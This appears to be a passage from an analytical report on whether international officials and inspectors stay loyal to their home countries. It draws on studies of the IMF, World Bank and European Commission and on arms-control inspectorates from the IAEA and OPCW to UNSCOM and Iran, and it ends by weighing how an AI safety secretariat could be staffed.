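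These counts show which governments succeed in getting posts, but not what the officials then do. The Nordic countries may have worked harder for their posts, or other governments may have accepted their candidates because they expected them to be fair. A count of posts treats both cases as national power. Measures of a country's neutrality did not predict its share of posts, which is some evidence against the second explanation, though a country's neutrality is not the same as its officials' honesty.

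Nationality is also a crude label. An Indian economist trained in Delhi and one trained in Chicago look the same in a table of nationalities, although they may approach a problem quite differently. Kharitonova and Bunina (2025), of a Russian state research institute, checked the published biographies of senior UN officials to see where they had studied.

The kind of person a country sends can also change. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to technical experts, partly to gain more control over organisations they see as a constraint. They argue that poorer states are less able to do this because they need the benefits that competent officials bring. If they are right, an estimate of how a country's nationals behave may no longer be accurate after the government that nominated them leaves office.

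### Money for the home country

The best evidence that an official's nationality can affect how money is allocated comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Governments nominate its commissioners, but the EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of them. In 2018 the economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider published a study of the commissioners for agriculture, who were responsible for the largest fund in the EU budget. They found that a country's share of the whole EU budget was about one percentage point higher, or some €850 million a year, while one of its nationals held the post. The country's share had not been rising before its commissioner took office, which supports a causal explanation.

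However, only a handful of people held the post, and commissioners are usually politicians, often former ministers, not career officials. The figures also cannot show how the money moved. A commissioner might have acted at the request of the prime minister at home, but might equally have understood the problems of farmers there better than those of farmers elsewhere.

Effects are larger among people whose job is to represent their countries. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's board could expect more than double the funding. Board members represent governments, as delegates do, so the finding shows the value of a seat but is not evidence about the loyalty of staff.

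Heinzel (2021), in *Divided loyalties?*, studied World Bank task team leaders, the officials who check that borrowing governments follow the procurement rules when choosing contractors for Bank-financed projects. Heinzel assembled more than 50,000 contracts from projects between 2000 and 2017 and compared each team leader's projects at home and abroad, so that constant personal traits, such as general leniency, could not explain the difference. Local firms won about 80 per cent of the contracts. They were 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win when the team leader came from the borrowing country. The gap shrank to 6 points once Heinzel controlled for conditions specific to a country in a given year, such as a change of government.

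The World Bank wants local firms to win contracts because more of the money then stays in the borrowing country, so their success under team leaders from that country is not necessarily a sign of favouritism. To test for favouritism, Heinzel looked at restricted bidding, which shuts out some or all competitors and which corruption researchers treat as a warning sign. Team leaders who favoured firms in their home countries would be expected to allow more of it. In most comparisons, restricted bidding was 7 to 8 percentage points less common when team leaders worked in their home countries, and the strictest comparison showed no clear difference. Heinzel concludes that the team leaders probably used their knowledge of the country to find capable local firms.

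That may well be right, but the test is weaker than it looks. In the same data, restricted bidding was associated with more contracts for foreign firms, perhaps because the category includes consultancy work. A team leader who wanted to help firms at home would therefore have had little reason to allow it. Heinzel got similar results with another warning sign, very short bidding periods, although data on bidding periods were missing for many contracts.

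Two further problems are harder to fix. Heinzel could establish the nationality of only 49 per cent of the team leaders, mostly from CVs and personal websites. Managers also assign staff selectively. At the World Bank and the IMF, they tend to send staff with prestigious backgrounds, nationality included, to economically powerful members. A team leader's projects in their home country may therefore differ from their projects elsewhere in ways that no statistical control captures.

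The inquiry into the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq observed in 2005 that UN staff were commonly asked for help by private parties from their home countries. An official who helps an exporter from home favours that country over the others, even though its foreign ministry may never hear of it.

### Bias without instructions

Some officials lean consistently in one direction for reasons unconnected with any government. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, followed 835 mission chiefs of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) between 1980 and 2016. A mission chief negotiates with a borrowing country and drafts the conditions of its loan, such as spending cuts or privatisation. Under the Fund's guidelines, staff should be non-partisan and treat member states uniformly.

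Lang and colleagues borrowed a method from research on courts, where a judge's harshness in earlier cases helps to predict the next sentence. For each mission chief, they worked out whether loans carried more conditions than expected for the country and year, leaving out the country whose conditions they were trying to explain. An official who served in Jamaica, Chile and then Argentina would get a score for Argentina based only on Jamaica and Chile.

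A mission chief one standard deviation stricter than average attached about 6 per cent more conditions, or 2.2 extra. Mission chiefs trained in economics departments known for favouring free markets asked for more spending cuts and market reforms. Lang and colleagues cannot say whether the departments formed these views or attracted students who already held them. They found no significant evidence that these differences shrank with years at the Fund, which gives little support to the hope that staff will come to share an outlook by working together.

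This result gives some support to Khrushchev's claim that there are no neutral men, but an effect of 6 per cent is far too small to prove it. The mission chief's bias also made no statistically significant difference when the borrower was a close ally of the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, probably because Washington takes an interest in such loans and leaves the staff less room for their own views. A powerful government that cares enough about a decision may get what it wants through the board or senior management, without needing a loyal national in the relevant post.

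### Agencies with Chinese heads

Most quantitative work on China concerns hiring. *Staffing the United Nations*, which draws on decades of UN personnel figures, found that the number of Chinese staff grew faster in agencies with a Chinese executive head. There were few Chinese staff throughout, however, and far more Americans and Europeans at every level. When the starting number is small, a few hires can produce a high growth rate. For example, an increase from ten Chinese officials to fifteen is growth of 50 per cent.

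A Chinese head may have preferred compatriots, or more Chinese candidates may have applied after seeing a compatriot in charge. Beijing may also have campaigned for the leadership of agencies where it was already building up staff. One could test these explanations by following an agency before, during and after a Chinese head's tenure, and comparing it with agencies whose heads came from other underrepresented countries.

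The evidence on what agencies do under such leaders is more reassuring. Political scientists examined 12,481 country projects at eleven international organisations between 1988 and 2022 and found only limited evidence that executive heads influenced them. They also ran an experiment with staff of international organisations and found little evidence that officials try to please a leader by guessing what a person of that nationality would want. But project records are suited to studying agencies that distribute money, and they would not show an early look at a confidential document or a private conversation about a technical standard.

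The same researchers surveyed the public in the United States and Brazil and concluded that rising powers improve their reputation by leading international organisations, but the organisations lose legitimacy. American leadership also reduced legitimacy, so people seem to object to control by great powers in general. The loss does not depend on the leader's conduct, so even an impartial head from either country would face it from the start.

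Governments may also treat an organisation differently once one of their nationals is in charge. *Informal state influence in international organizations* (2025) examines whether donors change their funding for specified purposes when this happens. Such a change would be evidence of the donor's conduct, since the executive head might not have asked for it.

### What seconded officials say about themselves

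The European Commission employs several hundred "seconded national experts", mostly civil servants on loan for up to six years. Their home employers keep paying their salaries and normally expect them to return. Their terms of employment make them the kind of officials Hammarskjöld thought least able to act independently. Trondal (2006) used surveys and interviews to challenge a long-held suspicion in Brussels that they serve their own governments from inside the Commission.

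Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, report on a larger survey sent in 2011 to all 1,098 experts then at the Commission, about 400 of whom answered. It asked how far the experts felt they acted as representatives of the Commission in their daily work, and how far as representatives of their country's government. It also asked how much weight they gave to the interests of each when putting forward a proposal. The researchers subtracted one answer in each pair from the other and found that, on average, the experts leaned towards the Commission.

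If they were thinking of their careers, experts who planned to return home should have identified less with the Commission, but the survey gave only weak support to this idea. Treatment in Brussels seemed to matter more, since experts who thought the Commission treated them like its permanent staff identified with it more closely. In related work, *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) found that organisational affiliation explained how far people saw themselves as experts better than most demographic characteristics did.

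Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found that experts seconded to the Commission were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their governments if their countries wanted to keep more powers at national level. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, which also draws on former experts, concluded that secondment creates little lasting loyalty to Europe, even though home governments had little influence on how the experts worked. Loyalty that lasts only as long as the job may be enough for drafting a regulation, but it is less reassuring if the official goes home knowing other countries' secrets.

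These findings depend on what the experts were willing to say. The Commission forbids seconded experts to take instructions from their governments, so anyone who claimed to represent a government came close to admitting misconduct. Subtracting one answer from the other corrects for people who choose high scores for everything, but not for people who give the answer they think they should. Nearly two-thirds of the experts did not reply, and those with divided loyalties had more reason than most to ignore the questionnaire. The link with fair treatment could also run in the other direction, since people who already identify with the Commission may notice fewer slights.

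Even candid experts can misjudge how nationality affects their work. A Polish official may sincerely feel like a servant of the Commission and still find the Polish position on coal more reasonable than a Dane would. Researchers would have to compare drafts by officials of different nationalities to detect this effect.

Asking officials to rate their colleagues rather than themselves avoids self-flattery. Heinzel cites a survey in which UN workers rated foreign staff as more impartial towards national actors than staff working in their own countries. But these ratings may repeat a stereotype, and the World Bank contracts give some reason to think that outsiders are too suspicious of officials who work in their own countries.

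### From allies to rivals

European governments disagree over farm subsidies, but they share a court and a body of law, and most of them are military allies. A Danish expert who displeases the Danish government risks a dull job on returning home, whereas Soviet and Chinese officials in earlier decades had far more to fear. We can therefore infer little about those officials from the weak effect of career plans in the 2011 survey. The results for experts from countries less keen on European-level powers are a hint that loyalty to home grows stronger when the government dislikes the organisation's purpose, as rival governments often will.

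A study of officials from rival states could also understate the effect of nationality. Colleagues bypassed the Soviet-led department at the UN, so a researcher who looked only at decisions might have found no Soviet bias and concluded that the staff were impartial.

Averages are a poor guide to espionage and sabotage. Suppose one official in twenty obeys a government and is 40 percentage points more likely than the others to decide in its favour. The average effect is then 2 points, which would be hard to detect in most of these studies. Another government deciding whether to hand over secrets would care much more about that one official than about the average.

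Better evidence would start with many comparable decisions, each linked to the officials who made it and to their nationality, contract and later career. Until recently, researchers lacked basic records even for executive heads. *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2025) provides a database of them for 18 organisations from 1980 to 2020. For ordinary staff, researchers could adapt the method used on the IMF's mission chiefs to test whether the same official treats the home country, its allies and its rivals differently, and whether the gap widens when relations between two governments deteriorate. An organisation could also give the same anonymised file to officials from rival states and have them judge it separately.

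Small numbers would remain a problem. Few Chinese nationals hold policy posts at the UN, and fewer still make decisions that one could compare.

None of these designs would show that an official had received instructions. If Chinese and American officials judged the same file differently, each might be applying what they had learned at university. Proving that an official was instructed requires the message itself or a witness to it, and governments and organisations rarely publish such evidence. The Soviet mission's replies about Vladimir Yakimetz's contract are on the public record because he took the UN to its tribunal.

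## Inspectors from rival states in arms control bodies, 1957 to 2026

A government that opens its weapons plants or factories to an international body worries more about an official who reports to a rival than about the average official. Arms control bodies have faced this worry since 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work. They rely on an inspectorate, a staff that checks on site whether states keep an agreement. The inspected state fears that inspectors will spy on it, while its rivals fear that they will overlook violations. If the inspected state picked its own inspectors, it would no longer fear spying, but its rivals would worry much more about overlooked violations.

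### Consent to inspectors at the IAEA

Under a system known as safeguards, the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its Statute gives staff and member states much the same duties as Article 100 of the UN Charter, and also forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. These duties apply to guards too. When recruiting staff, the agency considers members' contributions as well as geography.

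Soviet and Western officials worked together under these rules during the Cold War. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021) reports a staff of about 2,560 people from more than 125 countries.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Agency only to consult a state before designating inspectors for it. Rules that the Agency circulated at its fourth General Conference, in 1960, gave states more power. The Director General proposed an inspector by name, and the state had 30 days to say whether it accepted. It could also object later to someone it had accepted. The Director General then had to propose somebody else. If repeated refusals threatened to impede inspections, he could take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency.

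The model agreement for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the text published by FAS, an American research group, goes further and requires the Agency to "secure the consent of the State" to its inspectors. The teaching slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) present this rule under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". The state does not have to give a reason, so it can turn down every candidate from a rival country, one at a time, without mentioning nationality.

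To protect especially sensitive design information, the IAEA's model agreement lets inspectors examine it on the state's own premises without taking it away, as long as it stays available there for further examination. Within the Agency, only staff who need safeguards information for their work may see it. The Agency may publish summaries if the Board and the states concerned agree.

### Lists and secrets at the OPCW

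The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has inspected chemical plants and weapons stores under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The Convention also lets states refuse inspectors, but makes it harder for them to use refusals to delay inspections.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the rules for accepting and rejecting OPCW inspectors. The OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. A state has 30 days to reject anyone on the list in writing, with or without a reason, and anyone it does not reject is considered accepted. A rejected inspector cannot work in that state but can still work elsewhere. The state must give accepted inspectors visas valid for at least two years.

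A state may object to a serving OPCW inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone the notice names as part of the team. If refusals leave the OPCW short of inspectors, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.

The Convention has a stricter rule for challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another member of cheating. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. If the United States requested an inspection in China, no American or Chinese inspector could take part. The rule applies whatever an inspector's record, so excluding inspectors is not a judgment of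 their honesty, and the OPCW avoids an argument about loyalty during a crisis. The rule does not exclude allies, so a British inspector could join an inspection requested by the United States.

The requesting state may propose an observer, but the inspected state can refuse that person. The observer openly represents a government, as a delegate does, and is not an inspector. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so these arrangements are untested.

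During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may also limit what the team sees. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is not a violation. These limits protect secrets even from a disloyal inspector.

OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three grades by how much harm disclosure could do. The state that supplies a document chooses its grade.

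| Grade | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the Convention, a state, a firm or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their results, site plans, lists of customers |

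Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff see only what they need to know, and a high grade alone does not entitle them to read a document. The formal description of each post states how much access it gives. Inspectors may not record things they notice by chance that are unrelated to chemical weapons. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave, and the general ban on disclosure has no end date.

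The OPCW must also tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. China, for example, would know in advance that an American analyst in The Hague was about to get access to files on activities in China. The annex gives states no explicit veto, except over inspectors.

The penalties for leaking are weaker than the precautions against it. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline an official who leaks and, in serious cases, waive the official's immunity so that a court can try the case. But a government that asked for the leak is very unlikely to prosecute its own source. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a state whose secrets leak cannot claim damages from it.

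### UNSCOM in Iraq

Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors in the 1990s. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to get rid of the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

Few people knew how to dismantle a warhead full of nerve gas, and most of them worked for governments. UNSCOM therefore borrowed nearly all its experts, and their governments usually kept paying their salaries. Legally, most were experts on mission, not UN staff. Dag Hammarskjöld had advised against this kind of loan. UNSCOM sent American and British officials to search Iraq's security services while American and British air forces were patrolling the country.

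UNSCOM also needed intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with American pilots, and Israel supplied information and helped interpret photographs. With this help, UNSCOM traced large imports of material for growing bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme.

From 1996 some UNSCOM inspection teams carried scanners to record the radio traffic of Iraqi units that were moving evidence to keep it from them. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, knew about the recordings. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who helped organise them, later said that Washington took over the operation in 1998 and shared with UNSCOM only what it chose to.

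American agencies also used the inspections without UNSCOM's permission. In January 1999 US officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

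The newspapers relied largely on unnamed officials. The State Department said publicly that American intelligence had supported the inspections and had not used them to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied that he had allowed any spying. But in 2002 Ekéus told Swedish radio that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspectors for their own ends, including to locate Saddam Hussein. His statement carries weight because he had run UNSCOM for six years and had little reason to damage its reputation.

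Iraq had complained about American spies for years, and in November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew most of the others because it did not want Iraq to choose inspectors by nationality. All of them returned after Russia negotiated with Baghdad. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organisations whose methods UNSCOM had been studying.

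UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Apart from brief IAEA checks on stored uranium, inspections stopped for nearly four years, so governments had to guess at Iraq's weapons from much poorer evidence. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors since 1991, before most of the spying that later became public, and might have shut them out even without it. But the revelations showed that Iraq's complaint was partly true, which made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM.

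### UNMOVIC's new contracts

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its founding resolution required that staff be regarded as international civil servants subject to Article 100 and be drawn from the broadest possible geographical base. Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained.

UNMOVIC's new chairman, Hans Blix, was a Swedish lawyer who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. He ended the reliance on officials lent and paid by their governments. UNMOVIC's inspectors signed UN contracts, and the UN paid them out of the proceeds of Iraqi oil sales. They came from many more countries, and their training covered Iraqi history and culture as well as weapons. Governments could still pass intelligence to UNMOVIC, but Blix insisted that it give none in return.

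These changes had drawbacks. Former UNSCOM inspectors complained that Blix had given up experience for independence. Intelligence agencies want to know whether their tips were good, and they may offer fewer to someone who will not tell them. The new contracts could not remove every tie to a government. A chemist from a British defence laboratory might well want to work there again, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

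UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. The Americans later searched the country and found no stockpiles. This is evidence that Blix's inspectors did their job well, although a careless team would also have found little.

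The Washington Post reported in April 2002 that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to examine Blix's record at the IAEA. According to the newspaper, the CIA concluded that Blix had done what his powers allowed. Neither this conclusion nor Blix's independence persuaded the Bush administration that his inspections could settle the matter.

### The removal of José Bustani

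In the same month, the United States had José Bustani removed as Director-General of the OPCW. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had held the post since 1997. In May 2000 the member states had renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005.

According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the American representative asked Bustani to resign on 28 February 2002. The United States accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. In March it put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The vote was 17 for and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, which fell short of the required two-thirds of all members.

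The United States then called for a special session of the full membership. On 22 April the members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani immediately. Fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count towards the result.

Bustani argued that the OPCW's members had given in to an American threat to withhold funding. He has also said that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors would then have gone to Iraq, which could have weakened the case for war. The timing is consistent with his account, but American officials denied it, and some of their complaints about management may have been sincere.

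He took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also hears cases from OPCW staff. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the decision to remove him was political, so no tribunal could review it. The judges rejected both points and held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations".

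The tribunal ruled for Bustani on his dismissal in July 2003. It wrote that if member states could remove an executive head whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Members might still remove a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. Bustani had received no such hearing, and the members' reasons were "extremely vague". The tribunal found that the members had felt bound to act at the "insistent request of the United States", but it did not decide whether this pressure was a separate legal wrong.

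The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what it had already paid him on his departure, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and an Argentine diplomat already held the post. The United States had got the change of leadership it wanted, while all the member states shared the cost of the award. Any later head of the OPCW would know that a great power could force a dismissal and that a court might rule it illegal a year later.

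### Iran's refusals and accusations

The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 15 May 1974, lets Iran refuse inspectors. Iran used this right on an unusual scale in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who had been working there. *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) put the loss at about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, at higher levels, bomb material.

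Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, called Iran's measure "disproportionate and unprecedented" but admitted that the agreement formally permitted it. The Danish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement* to the Board complained that Iran was also denying visas to Agency officials.

Diplomats told reporters that the inspectors were French and German. Iran's Foreign Ministry linked the decision to an attempt by the United States and three European countries to misuse the Agency "for their own political purposes", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday that November. The ministry was complaining about governments, and offered no evidence that any inspector had misbehaved. The decision looks more like retaliation than a precaution against spying, although Iran may have had suspicions it did not publish. The Board took no action at its November meeting, according to the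 Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

The dispute over individual inspectors soon became much less important. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites too. Iran accused Grossi of preparing the way for the attacks with his reports. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors of any nationality into the bombed sites since the first strikes.

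Iranian officials have since made several complaints against the Agency, including one about fairness. In June 2026 the deputy foreign minister called an IAEA report a "tool of political pressure", according to *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an article from the French news agency AFP published by Space War. The article also noted that the IAEA had never condemned the strikes.

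In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more serious charge, saying that Grossi "has, in effect, become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to them. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) records no evidence for this and no immediate reply from the Agency. The attackers did not necessarily need a leak, because much of what the IAEA knows about Iran reaches the 35 governments on its Board, including the United States, through reports.

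Iran could also argue that Grossi has a conflict of interest. Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, and the United States can veto any candidate. But so can Russia and China, which have generally been friendlier to Iran. His candidacy gave every permanent member of the Security Council leverage over him, which is a good reason for the head of an inspectorate not to run for another office.

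Iran also has some reason to worry about leaks. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, a reward that would tempt some people in almost any organisation. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), Iran wrote to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the Agency's work must stay confidential.

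According to the same report, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, before the strikes of June 2025. Agency inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since the strikes. They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The only facility they have inspected since June 2025 is the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026.

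On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran wants an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. At the end of the month it was still rejecting the inspection demands and calling on the Agency to condemn the strikes (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

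### What a right to refuse protects and obstructs

A right to refuse inspectors lets a state keep out a suspected spy without proving the suspicion, which matters because the evidence is often secret. With this right, Iraq could have lawfully rejected Ritter and other inspectors with links to intelligence services, and would not have needed to expel a whole nationality.

Refusal also harms the individual less than dismissal does. In 1990 the UN Administrative Tribunal would not let the UN end the careers of three Chinese reporters because of what they might do in future. An inspectorate lets a state refuse an inspector on that kind of suspicion, but the inspector keeps the job and loses access only to that country. That is a fair compromise for someone who inspects many countries, though it is much harder on a specialist who has spent ten years on Iranian enrichment plants.

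A state can weaken inspections by using its right to refuse inspectors against the most skilled ones. Suppose twelve inspectors know a country's enrichment plants well and the state refuses the best four. The Agency can send four others of unquestioned integrity, but they may not notice that a pipe has moved or that an operator's explanation has changed since last year. The state has broken no rule, and nobody can show which violations the rejected inspectors would have found.

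The OPCW bars states from removing inspectors after notice of an inspection, but a state can still refuse the best specialists gradually, over several years. Under both systems, the remedy is to ask a council of governments for help, and its members may be divided about the state concerned. A state willing to accept an open confrontation can also refuse to let inspectors in, as Iran has done since 2025.

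The Agency could test a state's motives by offering equally skilled replacements from countries the state trusts. A government that fears French or German spies should accept a Russian or Chinese enrichment expert, but one with something to hide will find reasons to object to that expert too. If Iran accepted, Western governments would have to decide whether to believe a Russian inspector's report that nothing was missing.

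## How an AI safety secretariat could be staffed

Nobody has yet set up an inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety secretariat would be a permanent staff that assesses advanced AI systems or verifies an international agreement about them. To be of much use, it would need the trust of both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models. Its officials would face the same suspicions as nuclear inspectors. Many of the people qualified for the work have also spent years at the companies they would be checking.

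### Who staffs the existing bodies

The International AI Safety Report regularly summarizes research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. It grew out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025.

The 30 countries invited to the summit, including the United States and China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the membership list the UK government published in July 2025. Some advisers work for governments, such as Canada's chief science adviser, and others don't, such as the university professor Brazil nominated. They comment on drafts and advise the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio.

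The staff who run the International AI Safety Report answer to one government, Britain's. The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and the UK government (2025) promised to keep providing it until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home. This arrangement resembles the old bureau of the Universal Postal Union, which the Swiss postal administration supervised. China has to trust British officials to some extent, but the report summarises published research, so anyone can check it against the original studies.

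The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, considered three possible future hosts for such a report. It considered the network of national AI safety institutes the logical successor but an uncertain institution, and the OECD experienced but somewhat exclusive. It considered the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, to have less political baggage but weaker funding. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network's founding group, so if Beijing is to trust the secretariat, the Science Council's lack of money may be the easiest of these problems to fix.

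The General Assembly created the UN's own expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel writes an annual assessment and does not cover military AI, as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the resolution, had proposed. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

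Two of the places on the UN's AI panel went to nominees from the United States, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations. Two others went to Chinese scientists. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) identifies them as Song Haitao, dean of an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, an expert in cloud computing.

The United States opposed the list despite the equal numbers. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Mexico's delegate regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the whole list. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who its delegate said kept close links with Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank, according to the United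 Nations record. A promise to serve in a personal capacity does not remove the ties to which Ukraine objected.

National institutes carry out much of the official testing of advanced models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU linked theirs in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members included the United States but not China. The testers are national officials who cooperate across borders, much as the national secretaries in Sir Maurice Hankey's plan for the League would have done. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposed giving full decision-making powers only to countries with established institutes. It also proposed a secretariat with a small permanent component.

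### China's new organisation

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. According to Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said three days later that 38 countries had become founding members and that China was the first to ratify. The organisation was still being set up.

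The WAICO agreement creates a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through its articles on voting, money, membership and withdrawal but describes no rule on who may work in the Secretariat or who may instruct its staff. The Council could still adopt such rules. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a few early members might choose the first leaders and write the staff rules before most signatories can vote. Drummond's early recruits shaped the League's secretariat for a decade, and WAICO's first recruits could be just as influential. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the leadership was not yet settled.

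WAICO seems unlikely to do work that would severely test its staff's loyalty. Chinese state television reported in July that its priorities were training and other help for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. It also said membership would not unnecessarily restrict any country's AI development. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, told CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, that Beijing increasingly uses the language of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that it leads. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist or will mainly spread Chinese standards. The Secretariat's first appointments and contracts will provide some of the earliest evidence.

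### What proposals for an agency say about staff

In the best-known proposal, OpenAI's leaders called in May 2023 for an authority like the IAEA to oversee the most powerful AI. It would inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards, but their short statement did not discuss who would work there. People have often repeated the comparison since, usually when discussing the IAEA's powers. They much less often mention its rule that a state may reject any inspector without giving a reason.

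In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body of outside experts recommended a small AI office in the UN secretariat rather than an agency at that stage, though it thought states might later need a body for monitoring and verification. The report covers the functions of such a body in more detail than its staffing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sorted the proposals by function, beginning with scientific advice. It warned that rivalry over AI could spread into new institutions, as it already had into elections at the International Telecommunication Union.

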